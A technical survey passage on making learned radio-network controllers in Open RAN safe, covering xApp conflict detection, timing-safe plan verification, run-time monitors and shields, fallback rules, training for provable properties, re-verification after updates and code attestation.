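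The tests used an emulated base station with 50 resource blocks, six users and three slices. One xApp maximised throughput for the broadband slice, and another saved energy by giving that slice only about five blocks. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth, and neither xApp achieved its goal. The reported loss of throughput is about half in the introduction but 32% in the results section, for what appears to be the same pair. Two xApps with similar goals still lost 16%.

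With a tolerance of 0.25, the throughput xApp could run beside only the most similar of four others. With a tolerance of 0.5, it could run beside all of them except the energy saver, for which the severity was 0.59. The severity table's entry of exactly 0 between the fourth and fifth xApps must be wrong. It would mean that their measured performance was identical, yet their severities relative to the first are 0.33 and 0.59. An operator who relied on that entry would let the two run together at any tolerance.

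Only a small part of PACIFISTA's output is proof. Each developer declares which parameters an application controls, and if the declarations are complete, two applications with no parameter in common cannot be in direct conflict. The severity scores are statistical evidence, and even a true score of 0 does not establish that two applications agree. If each gives a slice 10 blocks half the time and 40 blocks the other half, but at opposite times, their distributions are identical even though they constantly disagree. Brach del Prever and colleagues leave the effect of actions at different times to future work. They also stress that two applications may conflict under one traffic load and not under another, so a profile covers only the conditions under which it was recorded.

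Much of the later work uses learned models to detect conflicts. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes GRAPHICA, a graph neural network that predicts all three types of conflict and identifies the xApp responsible. Such a detector may find connections that engineers have missed, but it can also overlook a conflict, so a proof would have to cover the detector as well. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) notes more generally that methods applied before deployment depend on the accuracy of their offline profiles and learned graphs. Other methods intercept commands at run time.

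A Markov chain could describe a direct conflict itself. Suppose one xApp sets a slice to 40 blocks and another sets it to 5, each at random moments about four times a second. The slice then has 40 blocks half the time and 22.5 on average, and a setting of 40 lasts a full second with probability e⁻⁴, or about 2%. With real xApps, the model would also need the rules by which each responds to the other's changes. PACIFISTA does not include such a model, and the cell-switching model has only one policy.

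### Proving that a plan is safe at every step

*VeraRAN* (Hou and Yang, 2026) proves properties of combined actions by checking plans in which a controller issues several commands over different O-RAN interfaces. Even if every command is valid and the final state is safe, the states in between may be unsafe, because commands arrive and take effect with different delays. For example, a plan might hand a phone over to a new cell and then put the old cell to sleep. The phone loses service if the sleep command takes effect first.

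In another example, ten resource blocks move from one slice to another. Suppose the slices have 30 and 20 blocks, and their total must never fall below 50. The total drops to 40 if the reduction takes effect first, but rises to 60 and then returns to 50 if the increase does. VeraRAN therefore holds back the reduction until the increase has taken effect. Neither order is safe in a cell with exactly 50 blocks, so the verifier has to check separately that the cell has at least 60.

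VeraRAN represents each command by up to six events, from the request to an independent observation of its effect, with minimum and maximum delays between them. It searches every permitted combination of delays and orders, and certifies a plan only if every run stays safe and finishes in time. When it finds a counterexample, it adds a rule that one command must wait for another to take effect, then checks the whole plan again.

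Hou and Yang tested plans written by language models. A model with 35 billion parameters produced 177 plans that passed a check of each command separately, but 51 of them (28.8%) could still become unsafe through timing. Of those 51, 50 were among the 81 plans for tasks with urgent deadlines, and 1 was among the 96 with relaxed deadlines. For a model with 4 billion parameters, 119 of 148 plans could become unsafe. The benchmark was built around such hazards, so the rate in a live network could be much lower.

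In a separate test, the repair step fixed all 144 plans, but the test included only kinds of plan that its rules were designed to handle. The repair step left 87% of the pairs of commands free to run in either order. State explosion is a problem here too, but many commands do not affect each other, so the verifier can skip most of their orderings. For plans of 20 to 40 commands, skipping them removed about 95% of the states, and 95% of the checks on the largest of these plans took at most 327 milliseconds.

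The proof depends on the declared delays and on knowing which signal shows that a command has taken effect. In simulated transfers of resource blocks, waiting for the message that a command had been accepted prevented the unsafe state in none of 30 runs, a fixed wait of 60 milliseconds prevented it in 17, and waiting for the change to take effect prevented it in all 30. If evidence of the change never arrives, VeraRAN withholds the next command, which can leave a plan unfinished.

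VeraRAN's guarantee covers one finite plan at a time. The throughput and energy xApps in the PACIFISTA tests have no such plan, because each keeps responding to measurements that the other has changed. Each change could pass VeraRAN's check while the allocation kept swinging back and forth.

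## Checking and overriding decisions at run time

An xApp that reacts to every new measurement never produces a finished plan to verify, so any check has to fit between one decision and the next. The slicing xApp that Soundrarajan and colleagues study makes a decision every 250 milliseconds. Zangooei and colleagues allowed 600 seconds for one verification query, enough time for 2,400 of those decisions, and even VeraRAN's checks of large plans can take longer than 250 milliseconds. A few comparisons, a lookup in a precomputed table, or one pass through a small model would fit.

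An engineer can use such a check to raise an alarm, to replace the action, or to take control away from the learned model.

| Mechanism | Effect on the action | Information it needs | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | None; it raises an alarm | A description of normal or forbidden behaviour | At most, that every breach of an exactly stated rule triggers an alarm |
| Shield | Replaces an unsafe action with a permitted one | The permitted actions in each state, which usually requires a model of the cell | Every executed action is permitted; the cell stays safe if the model and measurements are right |
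| Fallback | A simple trusted rule takes over | A switching condition, and a rule that works from the state at the switch | Whatever engineers have proved about the rule, if the switch comes in time |

### A monitor that guesses the slice

The decision-tree verifier of Soundrarajan and colleagues is a monitor that runs as a second xApp beside the controller. It infers which of the three slices a user belongs to from the user's bitrate, packet count and buffer size. The operator already knows the slice, but the inference is useful because a trained controller treats each slice differently, which leaves a recognisable pattern in the measurements. If the tree assigns a low-delay user to the broadband slice, the traffic may have changed, the controller may have stopped treating the slice as it did in training, or the tree may be wrong.

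The data came from an urban network emulated on Colosseum, a large radio testbed, and covered two controllers, one that maximised bitrate and one that kept buffers short. The bitrate controller had few samples, so the researchers used a generative model to enlarge the set to 10,000. They trained the verifier with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on less than 0.1% of the samples used to train the controller.

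The verifier identified the correct slice in 82% of cases for the bitrate controller and 91% for the buffer controller. The buffer controller is easier to check because short buffers form a clear pattern, whereas the bitrate controller's broadband measurements overlap with those of machine-type devices. For the buffer controller, the verifier correctly identified 98% of broadband samples but only 87% of low-delay ones.

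If the verifier checked each user at every decision and reported every mismatch, an error rate of 18% would produce about 43 alarms per user per minute. An operator could reduce these by requiring 11 mismatches among the last 20 checks before raising an alarm. If the errors were independent, fewer than 1 in 4,000 such windows would raise a false alarm. The rate would probably be higher, because a user's unusual traffic tends to last for a while, which makes errors cluster. The rule would also leave a real fault unreported for almost three seconds.

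The paper illustrates three kinds of failure that the verifier can flag. In the first, the measurements for a slice drift away from those in the training data. In the second, the verifier assigns a sample to the wrong slice, which may indicate a bias or error in what the controller learned. In the third, nearly identical measurements get conflicting answers at different times.

Soundrarajan and colleagues describe this as a consistency check, not a formal guarantee. The verifier learned to recognise normal behaviour from examples, and nobody has proved that it flags every bad decision. It also receives only the measurements, not the allocation. If the controller suddenly gives the low-delay slice a single block, the verifier cannot detect the problem until the buffer starts to fill.

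The researchers accept this weakness for speed. Exact solvers are too slow for run-time checks, especially over several decisions. Some methods for explaining neural networks are also slow and can take hours to produce a global explanation. A decision tree of limited depth is fast to train and run. The paper describes the verifier as suitable for near-real-time use but gives no measured running time. The claim is plausible because a small tree needs only a few comparisons.

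When the verifier reports a failure, the operator can update, withdraw or replace the model, or call in an engineer. All of these take much longer than 250 milliseconds, so the operator needs a shield to prevent the bad allocation.

### The nearest permitted allocation

Suppose a cell has 100 resource blocks and reserves at least 20 for the low-latency slice. The learned controller proposes 70 for broadband, 22 for machine-type devices and 8 for low latency. This proposal stays within the cell's 100 blocks but gives the low-latency slice 12 too few.

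A common choice is the permitted allocation with the smallest sum of squared changes. Here, that means taking six blocks from each of the other slices, giving 64, 16 and 20. The sum of squares is 36 + 36 + 144 = 216, compared with 288 if all 12 blocks came from broadband.

The nearest permitted allocation can still be a bad one. If the proposal is 88, 4 and 8, the nearest permitted allocation is 80, 0 and 20, which cuts off the machine-type devices. The shield's rules allow this because the operator forgot to set a minimum for that slice.

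Correcting one violation at a time can also fail. Suppose the controller proposes 70, 30 and 8, which breaks both the minimum and the total. Raising the low-latency slice from 8 to the minimum of 20 brings the total to 120, and scaling everything back to 100 leaves that slice with only 16.7. Scaling first and then raising the slice to 20 gives a total of about 113. A shield has to enforce both rules together, which here gives 60, 20 and 20, the nearest allocation that satisfies them.

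In *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) use corrections of this kind in DeRAN, a system that replaces a trained neural network with readable formulas and rules. DeRAN's shield applies its corrections in a fixed order of priority, so an engineer would have to check that later corrections preserve the effect of earlier ones. They ran DeRAN on an indoor 5G network with 14 smartphones, where it made a decision every 500 milliseconds.

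### Looking ahead

A fixed minimum needs no model of the cell, but it reserves 20 blocks even when the slice has nothing to send. A shield that takes the queue into account can be less restrictive.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define such a shield through a game between the controller and its environment. Some states are unsafe, such as an overflowing buffer. A state is *dangerous* if the environment can eventually force the system into an unsafe state whatever the controller does. All remaining states form the *winning region* W. In a state s, the shield permits

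{a : every state that can follow s under action a lies in W}.

From any state in W, the controller therefore has at least one action that keeps the system in W.

Suppose the low-latency buffer holds 100 units, at most 40 units arrive per interval and every block carries at least 2. With q units waiting and b blocks granted, the worst case for the next queue is q + 40 − 2b. Keeping it at 100 or less requires

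b ≥ (q − 60) / 2.

A proposal of 8 blocks is therefore acceptable if at most 76 units are waiting. At 84 units, the slice needs 12 blocks, so the shield changes 70, 22 and 8 to 68, 20 and 12. The slice needs the full 20 blocks only when the buffer is full.

Now suppose that the other slices have reserved 82 blocks, leaving at most 18 for the low-latency slice. In the worst case, its queue grows by 4 units per interval. Any queue above 96 units is dangerous because it can overflow at the next step. Queues above 92 units can reach that range, so they are dangerous too. Repeating this reasoning shows that even an empty queue is dangerous. The winning region is therefore empty, so no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the safety requirement in such cases.

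A probabilistic shield is less strict and permits an action if the system can still keep the risk of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a limit ε. This does not keep the controller's actual risk below ε, because the shield assumes that the controller will behave as safely as possible after each action. Suppose an action carries a 10% risk each time, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield permits the action at every step, so a controller that takes it four times faces a total risk of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

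Finding the dangerous states takes time proportional to the size of the model, and engineers can do it before deployment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the risk of every state-action pair and uses the results to list the permitted actions for each step. The controller chooses only from that list. Little computation remains for run time, but state explosion limits the size of the model. Könighofer and colleagues say current methods can handle billions of states, and just five buffers with levels from 0 to 100 have more than 10 billion combinations of levels.

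### Wrong models and late measurements

The queue-based shield fails in a deep fade, as the earlier buffer proof did. If each block carries only 1 unit, a queue of 84 units that is given 12 blocks can grow to 112. The fixed minimum of 20 blocks also fails, because the queue can still reach 104.

The shield can fail when measurements arrive late, even if its model is right. Suppose the latest report shows a queue of 60 units but is one interval old, and the slice has received 10 blocks since then. Up to 40 units may have arrived while the blocks removed only 20, so the queue may now hold 80. A shield that acts on the reported 60 permits a grant of zero blocks, and the queue can then reach 120.

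An engineer can fix this by making the shield assume the longest queue consistent with the report, here 80, which requires at least 10 blocks. The shield then reserves more blocks whenever reports are late. If a modified phone reports a better channel than it has, such a margin helps only if the engineer knows how large the exaggeration can be.

### SafeSlice: a shield with a learned model

*SafeSlice* (2025) replaces the hand-written model of the cell with a trained one. XGBoost predicts the average latency for a slice's users from each slice's share of the traffic, the proposed allocation and the previous latency. If the prediction exceeds the limit in the SLA, the shield replaces the proposed allocation with the closest one whose predicted latency is acceptable. The training reward also falls steeply as latency approaches the limit, which discourages the controller from proposing such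 allocations.

The test simulated one base station with slices for video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. The gaming traffic came from recordings of two real games, and statistical models generated the rest. The controller divided the capacity among the slices every 100 milliseconds. It was trained with a gaming latency limit of 10 milliseconds, then tested on familiar or unfamiliar traffic with a limit of 10 or 5 milliseconds.

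| Measure | Largest reported reduction against the baselines |
|---|---|
| Average latency over a long run | 83.23% |
| Individual latency violations | 93.24% |
| Resource use | 22.13% |

These figures are best cases, and they don't all use the same baseline. One baseline was an ordinary learned controller with the same reward, and the other was a controller trained with explicit constraints. SafeSlice used more resources than the ordinary controller, so the resource saving must be relative to the constrained one. Even a 93% reduction leaves about 7% of the baseline's violations.

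The latency model had a typical error (root mean square) of 4.42 on a scale from 0 to 50, presumably in milliseconds. If errors were normally distributed with that spread, the actual latency would exceed a 5-millisecond limit about one time in three when the model predicted 3 milliseconds. Reaching 99.999% reliability would take a margin of almost 19 milliseconds, far more than the limit. The errors may well be smaller at low latencies, but the paper does not report them separately by latency range. It reports more violations under a stricter limit and suggests the model's error as a possible reason.

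The paper also states that a perfect latency model would have performed only slightly better. If so, most of the remaining violations have a cause other than model error, possibly that no allocation could have met the limit. The largest average frame size in the gaming traces is about 59 kilobytes, and the simulated cell carries 18.75 kilobytes per millisecond. Two frames of that size arriving together would take more than 6 milliseconds to send, even using the cell's full capacity. The published algorithm always selects from the set of safe allocations and has no step for when that set is empty.

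The paper also does not report how long the shield takes. One prediction takes little computation, since 100 trees with a maximum depth of 9 need at most 900 comparisons, but the search makes a prediction for every candidate allocation. Dividing the whole cell among three slices in steps of 10% gives 66 candidates, while steps of 1% give 5,151 candidates and up to 4.6 million comparisons. An engineer would have to measure the slowest search as well as the average one, and decide what the cell does if the search is still running when the next allocation is due.

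### Falling back on a simple rule

One reason to have a fallback is that the set of permitted actions can be empty. Könighofer and colleagues give braking and landing as examples of predefined actions for a vehicle that has left its winning region. A cell cannot stop serving its users, so its fallback has to be a usable resource allocation, such as a fixed share for each slice.

The switch must happen while the simple rule can still keep the system safe. In the buffer example with a sufficient channel, always granting 20 blocks prevents overflow if the queue starts at 100 units or fewer. If switching takes one interval, during which the learned controller might grant nothing, the switch must begin by the time 60 units are waiting. If it takes two intervals, the threshold falls to 20 units, and the fallback would run much of the time.

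The rule must also be fast. *SafeSlice* describes an earlier system, OnSlicing, that switches to a rule-based method when a neural network predicts that a slice will miss its requirements. That method searches a grid of possible allocations, which *SafeSlice* calls too slow for real-time use.

DeRAN stores past decisions after which the slices met their targets. When a small neural network rates a proposed action as risky, DeRAN instead uses the stored decision from the most similar situation. Similar conditions can still develop differently, so past success is evidence that the decision will work, not a guarantee. DeRAN also makes this substitution after the rule-based corrections. If the operator has since raised the low-latency minimum from 20 to 30 blocks, an old decision could violate the new rule unless the shield checks it again.

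*FAROS* (Eftekhari, Mortazavi and colleagues, 2026) combines a shield with a fallback and measures how often the shield intervenes. The controller manages three groups of users, and for each group it can raise or lower resources by 10%, switch the scheduling rule, do both, or do nothing. When a forecast of service quality is too low or a risk score is too high, the shield forbids any reduction in resources. It also forbids doing nothing if recent forecasts have been poor. If the shield rules out all three of the controller's preferred actions, the fallback switches the scheduling rule.

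In 150,000 simulated decisions from deliberately risky starting points, the learned controller proposed a forbidden reduction 16.79% of the time, and the shield blocked every one. Eftekhari and colleagues stress that this result shows the rule was enforced, not that the network is safe. Their simulation has no shared limit on resource blocks, so it cannot show whether the groups' combined demands would fit in one cell. The shield also detects forecast errors late, because it can score a forecast only eight steps after making it.

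A fixed threshold rule recovered from 97.57% of the risky situations, compared with 90.56% for the learned controller and its shield, and earned a higher average reward. The designers had matched the rule to the simulation, so its lead might shrink in a real cell. Even so, an operator who already needs a trusted rule as a fallback should test whether the learned controller improves on it. The survey by Lu and colleagues lists run-time monitoring and rollback among the things a policy trained in simulation needs. Rollback is useful only if the older policy is good enough to run the cell.

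### Proving some regions and shielding the rest

A shield that performs a complicated check at every step can take far longer to run than the controller it protects. Corsi, Amir and colleagues reduce this running time by proving in advance where the controller needs no shield (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

The method first splits the input range into regions and uses sampling to estimate which ones are safe. It then uses Marabou to try to prove that those regions are safe, and adds any region with a counterexample to the unsafe set. In one task, this left about 60,000 unsafe regions on average. Searching them all at every step would use up much of the time saved, so a clustering step merges them into fewer, larger regions. At run time, the shield switches on only when the input lies in one of these merged regions. They may contain some safe inputs,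 which takes extra time but does not weaken the guarantee.

Corsi and colleagues tested the method on two robot-navigation tasks, with five neural networks for each. The five networks for the first task, Particle World, had no collisions in 100 random trials, yet the verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. Proving the safe regions took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network.

| Task | Running time with the shield always on | Running time with the shield on only where needed | Share of steps with the shield on |
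|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 31 to 40 times the unshielded time | 13 to 22 times | 29% to 45% |
| Mapless Navigation | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times | 1% to 62% |

For Mapless Navigation, the researchers used sampling instead of formal proofs, so those savings come with only a probabilistic assurance. The multiples also depend on how complex the shield is, and it contained 1,000 logical formulas in each task.

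Whether this overhead matters depends on the speed of the control loop. If a neural network takes 0.1 milliseconds per decision, a factor of 40 raises that to 4 milliseconds. This is easily acceptable for an xApp that acts every 250 milliseconds, but is eight times the length of a 0.5-millisecond slot.

No one seems to have tried verification-guided shielding on a RAN yet. It would save no time on the fixed minimum of 20 blocks, because comparing two numbers is quicker than finding which region an input belongs to. It could help where the shield has to look ahead over several queues, or where a dApp has only a few milliseconds. A slicing controller the size of CMARS would be a reasonable candidate. For the buffer example, the verifier would have to prove that the controller grants at least (q − 60)/2 blocks throughout a region, which is a linear condition that Marabou can handle. The proof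 would need to use the same cautious estimate of the queue as the shield. Otherwise, a late report of 60 units could place the cell in a proved region and leave the shield off while 80 units are waiting.

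## Training and updating models so that proofs hold

A verification-guided shield stays off wherever a verifier has proved the controller safe, so its list of safe regions is valid only for the weights that were verified. If the operator retrains the controller and keeps the old list, the shield may stay off where the new controller is unsafe. Any proof about a trained model can become outdated in this way. An operator who wants to rely on proofs has to train models whose properties a verifier can prove, and then notice each change that invalidates a proof.

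### Retraining on counterexamples

When the verifier finds a counterexample, a developer can add it to the training data, retrain the network, and verify again, repeating until the verifier returns UNSAT. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system around this loop in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros*. The system produced networks that satisfied their requirements in five applications, and it ran 2.8 times as fast on average as the plain loop, partly because its training takes the requirements into account. Earlier work at ByteDance, which Tan, Zhu and Guo describe in *Building Verified Neural Networks with Specifications for Systems*, tried the idea on learned database indexes.

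The small slicing controller from the discussion of single decisions shows why one round may not be enough. It computes

y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where x₁ is the load and x₂ the channel quality. A worse channel should never lower the allocation, but at full load a drop in x₂ from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers it from 2.8 to 2.6. Raising the first coefficient from 2 to 3 repairs this case, because the allocation is then 3 at both points. The verifier would still find another counterexample at half load, where a drop in x₂ from 1 to 0.8 cuts the allocation from 1.5 to 0.9. Setting the second coefficient to zero removes every counterexample. But the controller now computes 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which gives a fully loaded slice nothing at all when its channel is perfect. The developer has a proof and a worse controller, and needs a second requirement, such as a minimum allocation at full load.

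Training a real neural network changes thousands of weights at once, so correcting the output for one input can break it for another, and the cycle of verification and retraining is not guaranteed to end. In reinforcement learning, a counterexample also does not include the correct output. When the slice controller CMARS jumps from 3 units to 29 after a tiny change in its inputs, at least one of the two allocations must be wrong, but verification does not show which. A developer could penalise the difference between them or start more training runs from that state. Zangooei and colleagues suggest retraining on such counterexamples but leave it to future work, so its effect on CMARS's SLA violations is unknown.

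### Rewarding provable behaviour

A verifier's yes-or-no answer is a poor training signal, since early in training the answer is almost always no. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, replace it with a score. Bound propagation encloses the possible outputs in a range, and the score is the share of that range that the requirement allows. Suppose the range for a slice is 8 to 16 blocks and the requirement is at least 10. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75. (This doesn't mean that three quarters of the inputs are safe, because the outputs may cluster anywhere in the range.) Training maximises

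(1 − λ)·R + λ·V,

where R is the ordinary reward, V the verifier's score and λ a weight between 0 and 1. The best results came with λ = 0.25.

Yang and colleagues applied this to Orca, which adjusts the window set by Cubic, the standard internet congestion control algorithm. The window is the amount of data allowed in transit, and Orca multiplies it by a factor between ¼ and 4. The window should not grow after a run of long queueing delays or shrink after a run of short ones. To check this at each step of a test, the team split the relevant range of delays into 50 pieces and tried to certify each piece separately.

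| Requirement | Pieces certified, Orca | Pieces certified, C3 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth after long delays | 24% to 44% | 54% to 69% |
| No shrinking after short delays | 14% to 43% | 67% to 75% |

A third requirement was that 5% noise in the measured delay should change the window by at most 1%. C3 met it with a complete certificate in 44% to 70% of steps, and Orca did so in fewer than 5%.

The extra term did little harm to performance in these tests. Bandwidth use was comparable to Orca's, and the 95th percentile of queueing delay was 7% to 38% lower with small buffers and 29% to 78% lower with large ones. This makes sense because not enlarging the window when queues are long is good practice anyway. A requirement that conflicts with the reward would presumably reduce performance more.

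Each certificate also applies to only one step of one run, because only the delay varies over a range while the other measurements keep the values observed at that step. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach a controller that satisfies the requirement for all inputs. A piece of the delay range without a certificate may still satisfy the requirement, since interval bounds are loose. Yang and colleagues describe the score as a smooth measure of how close the controller is to a proof, but it is zero whenever the whole output range violates the requirement, whether by one packet or by a hundred.

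Some of the test recordings came from commercial 4G networks, but Orca runs at the sender, not in the RAN. The later version, *Canopy*, is also a congestion controller and uses the same approach. CMARS would be a natural candidate for a RAN trial because its training already limits SLA violations, and Zangooei and colleagues suggest treating property violations as another cost in that kind of training.

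### Networks that are monotone by construction

A developer can also choose a structure that makes the property true whatever the training does. Consider

y = ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Neither unit's value can increase when the channel x₂ improves or decrease when the load x₁ rises. Both units have positive output weights, so the allocation satisfies the channel rule for every input, and no verifier is needed. At full load, the allocation is 1 with a perfect channel and 3 with the worst one.

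The argument extends to any number of layers. In the first layer, the developer allows only non-negative weights on the load and only non-positive weights on the channel quality, and leaves the weights on other inputs free. All later weights must be non-negative. Because ReLU is a non-decreasing function, the output then never falls as load rises and never rises as channel quality improves. This monotonicity is exact, whereas the CMARS checks let the allocation move in the wrong direction by up to 7 levels in the 15-level versions and up to 15 in the 30-level ones.

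With ReLU units, the output of a network under this restriction can only curve upwards, so each further unit of load adds at least as many blocks as the one before. The network therefore cannot model a slice that needs many blocks for its first users and fewer for each later one, although a cap after the network or a different kind of unit would help.

The method also fails for a controller that scores each allocation level separately, as CMARS does. Suppose level 3 scores 2x₁ and level 29 scores 1 + 0.5x₁. Both scores rise with the load, yet the controller picks level 29 at zero load and level 3 at full load. A monotone CMARS would have to output a single number and round it to a level. It could still increase the allocation sharply after a small change in input, so robustness would need a separate check. Zangooei and colleagues mention monotone networks as an option for controllers like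 theirs but do not test one.

### Choosing among trained models

Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different networks. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) use this variation in *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*. They assume that good networks make similar decisions while bad networks each go wrong in different ways, and they call this the Karenina hypothesis, after Tolstoy's remark about happy families.

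For each pair of networks, a verifier looks for an input on which the outputs differ by at least α, and a binary search over α finds the largest possible disagreement. A network's score is the average of its largest disagreements with each of the others, and the procedure repeatedly discards the quarter of networks with the highest scores. Suppose the largest disagreement is 2 blocks between controllers A and B, 15 between A and C, and 14 between B and C. The scores for A, B and C are then 8.5, 8 and 14.5, so C is discarded first.

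The clearest published result comes from a standard exercise in which a cart balances a pole. Amir and colleagues trained 16 networks that all succeeded on a short track, then compared them on one about four times as long. Seven rounds of the procedure discarded 13 networks and kept three. In 20,000 trials on the longer track, all three did well, as did two of the discarded networks. The other 11 did poorly or only moderately well. The researchers report that the procedure also successfully ranked versions of the congestion controller Aurora. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024) extends the tests to networks that do arithmetic, but none of these benchmarks is a RAN controller.

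The verifier bounds how far two networks can disagree, but it doesn't prove that either is right. If every candidate was trained in a simulator without deep fades, they may all choose the same bad allocation. Selection doesn't reduce ordinary performance, since every candidate has already earned a high reward, but it takes a lot of computation. For an output between 0 and 32 blocks, finding the disagreement to the nearest block takes five queries per pair. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs and so need 600 queries, which would take 100 hours on one machine at ten minutes per query.

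### Why an update needs a new proof

Zangooei and colleagues ran the same queries on Pensieve, the video controller, at successive points in its training to check that higher measured throughput would not lead to a much lower bitrate. Violations became rarer as training went on, but some queries that the verifiers had proved safe at one checkpoint became unsafe at a later one.

An UNSAT answer covers one function over one set of inputs. Retraining produces a different function, as does quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory and time, so the proof no longer applies. Suppose a controller grants 3.3 + 8.4q blocks when a fraction q of the buffer is full. At q = 0.8, it grants 10.02 blocks and meets a minimum of ten. Rounding the two numbers to 3 and 8 lowers the grant to 9.4. Tools such as QEBVerif, cited in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language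 Challenge* (2025), can bound the error that quantisation introduces. It is simpler to verify the quantised network itself, provided the verifier supports its arithmetic.

A change in input scaling is easier to miss because the weights stay the same. Suppose the software divides the queue length by 100 units, the size of the buffer, and an update changes the divisor to 200. A queue of 90 units then becomes an input of 0.45 instead of 0.9, and the grant drops from 10.86 blocks to 7.08. The old theorem about inputs above 0.8 is still true, but it no longer applies to any real queue because even a full buffer now gives an input of only 0.5.

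Some guarantees still hold after a model is updated. A monotone network stays monotone after retraining if the training preserves the signs of the weights. It also stays monotone after quantisation, because rounding cannot turn a non-negative weight negative, and after any rescaling that preserves order. Other guarantees can be transferred by bounding how much the old and new models differ. If the old model always grants at least 12 blocks in some region, and a verifier proves that the new one never differs from it by more than 2 there, the new model grants at least 10. The verifier has to analyse both networks at once, so this method is probably worthwhile only when it replaces many separate proofs. Research on incremental verification, such as *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), aims to reuse work from earlier queries.

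Proofs are hardest to keep valid for components that learn while in service. Concordia continually replaces the running times in its trees, and CloudRIC's agent learns on the live system, so a proof about the current values may be out of date within minutes. For such components, proofs stay valid only for properties that the component's structure or a shield enforces.

### One model from data to withdrawal

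A slicing xApp might have to grant the low-delay slice at least ten blocks whenever that slice's buffer is more than 80% full. In the O-RAN workflow that Soundrarajan and colleagues describe, the operator's Service Management and Orchestration system (SMO) collects measurements from the network and can also host the training software and a catalogue of trained models. The RICs, CUs and DUs then run the models. The checks discussed so far fit into this workflow as follows.

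| Stage | Check | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Measurements lie within the ranges the proof will assume | Units, scaling constants, range of each input |
| Training | Reward and SLA tests; counterexample search on candidates | Training data, random seed, counterexamples found |
| Catalogue | Full verification of the exact file to be deployed, after quantisation | Model version and fingerprint, property, input ranges, verifier version, every result |
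| Deployment | Package signature; fingerprint and scaling match the catalogue | Cells served, environment assumptions, other applications present |
| Monitoring | Inputs stay in range; traffic and channel stay within the assumptions | Breaches, alarms, shield interventions |
| Withdrawal | The replacement's proof fits the cell as it is now | Reason, and the version that took over |

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. "Every result" includes "unknown" results. A cautious operator would treat these as failures, or keep a shield on for the affected inputs.

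Verifying a model before it enters the catalogue can be slow, but it need not delay an update for days. The 420 queries for a 30-level CMARS could take one verifier 70 hours. Because the queries are independent, 42 machines would finish them in at most 100 minutes, which is fast enough for a model that the operator retrains every night.

New weights, a new number format, different preprocessing or a changed list of allocation levels should each trigger re-verification. So should a new SLA. If the minimum rises from ten blocks to twelve, the old proof doesn't show that the unchanged model meets the new requirement. A breach of an environment assumption calls for a different response. If the buffer proof assumes that at most 20 units arrive per interval and the monitor records 23, the model needs no new proof, but the engineer has to redo the buffer proof with a higher limit or train a controller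 that can handle the higher arrivals. An alarm at 18 units would give some warning before arrivals exceed the assumed limit.

Rolling back to an older version needs the same care. Last month's model may have a valid proof, but if the operator has since changed the scaling of the buffer input, that proof assumes the wrong scaling.

### Attestation

All of this assumes that the running xApp is the one in the catalogue. O-RAN's security tests cover the signature on an application's package when the operator installs it. But according to *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026), the specifications define no concrete way to check that the application remains unaltered while it runs. A 2025 O-RAN ALLIANCE study of application lifecycle security lists hash checks as a potential requirement but questions whether they are feasible.

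Alimohammadi and colleagues propose that the RIC itself perform the check. It sends the application a fresh number called a seed. A small agent inside the application computes a hash over the seed and the program code in memory, and returns the result. The RIC does the same calculation on a trusted copy of the code and compares the results. Because the seed changes each time, an attacker cannot replay an old answer. If the results differ, the RIC can isolate the application, restrict its permissions or shut it down, following policies set in the SMO.

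In a prototype with a 10-megabyte xApp, one check took less than 40 milliseconds with each of four hash functions. Forty milliseconds is longer than the fastest xApp control loop, but the check runs periodically, outside the loop. Performance with many xApps or heavy traffic remains untested.

The prototype detected altered code and newly injected code. It did not detect changes elsewhere, because it skips writable memory, whose contents change in normal operation. This matters for learned components because software commonly loads a neural network's weights as data. If the weights are in writable memory, an attacker could replace them without changing the hash. An operator could reduce this risk by loading fixed weights into read-only memory and including them in the check, but a model that learns in service has no fixed weights to use as a reference.

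Even perfect attestation would establish only that the approved software is running. A CMARS controller that jumps from 3 units to 29 would pass if it was the version the operator had approved. Attestation can show that the running program is the one the proof covers or, if there is no proof, the one covered by the tests the operator relied on.

### What operators and suppliers ask for

Industry takes part in this research. Two Nokia employees co-wrote the attestation proposal, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE partly funded the decision-tree monitor by Soundrarajan, who works at the equipment maker Tejas Networks. Their work concerns software integrity and run-time monitoring, not proofs about a model's decisions.

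The O-RAN security documents that Alimohammadi and colleagues review similarly focus on registration, identity, signed packages and authorised access, which establish where an application comes from and what it may access. The EU AI Act accepts statistical evidence even for high-risk systems, so it gives suppliers no direct reason to go beyond that. Certification could give them one. Lu and colleagues relate run-time verification to the certification path through O-RAN's Open Testing and Integration Centres, and such a centre could also run a verifier before deployment.

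Verification tools such as Marabou need the neural network's weights, which a supplier of third-party applications may regard as a trade secret. If the supplier runs the verifier itself, the operator has to trust the result. A test centre might ease this problem, as it could receive the weights in confidence, repeat the queries and publish the model's fingerprint with the properties it satisfies. The operator would still have to supply the input ranges and the assumptions about its own cells, because the supplier cannot know them.
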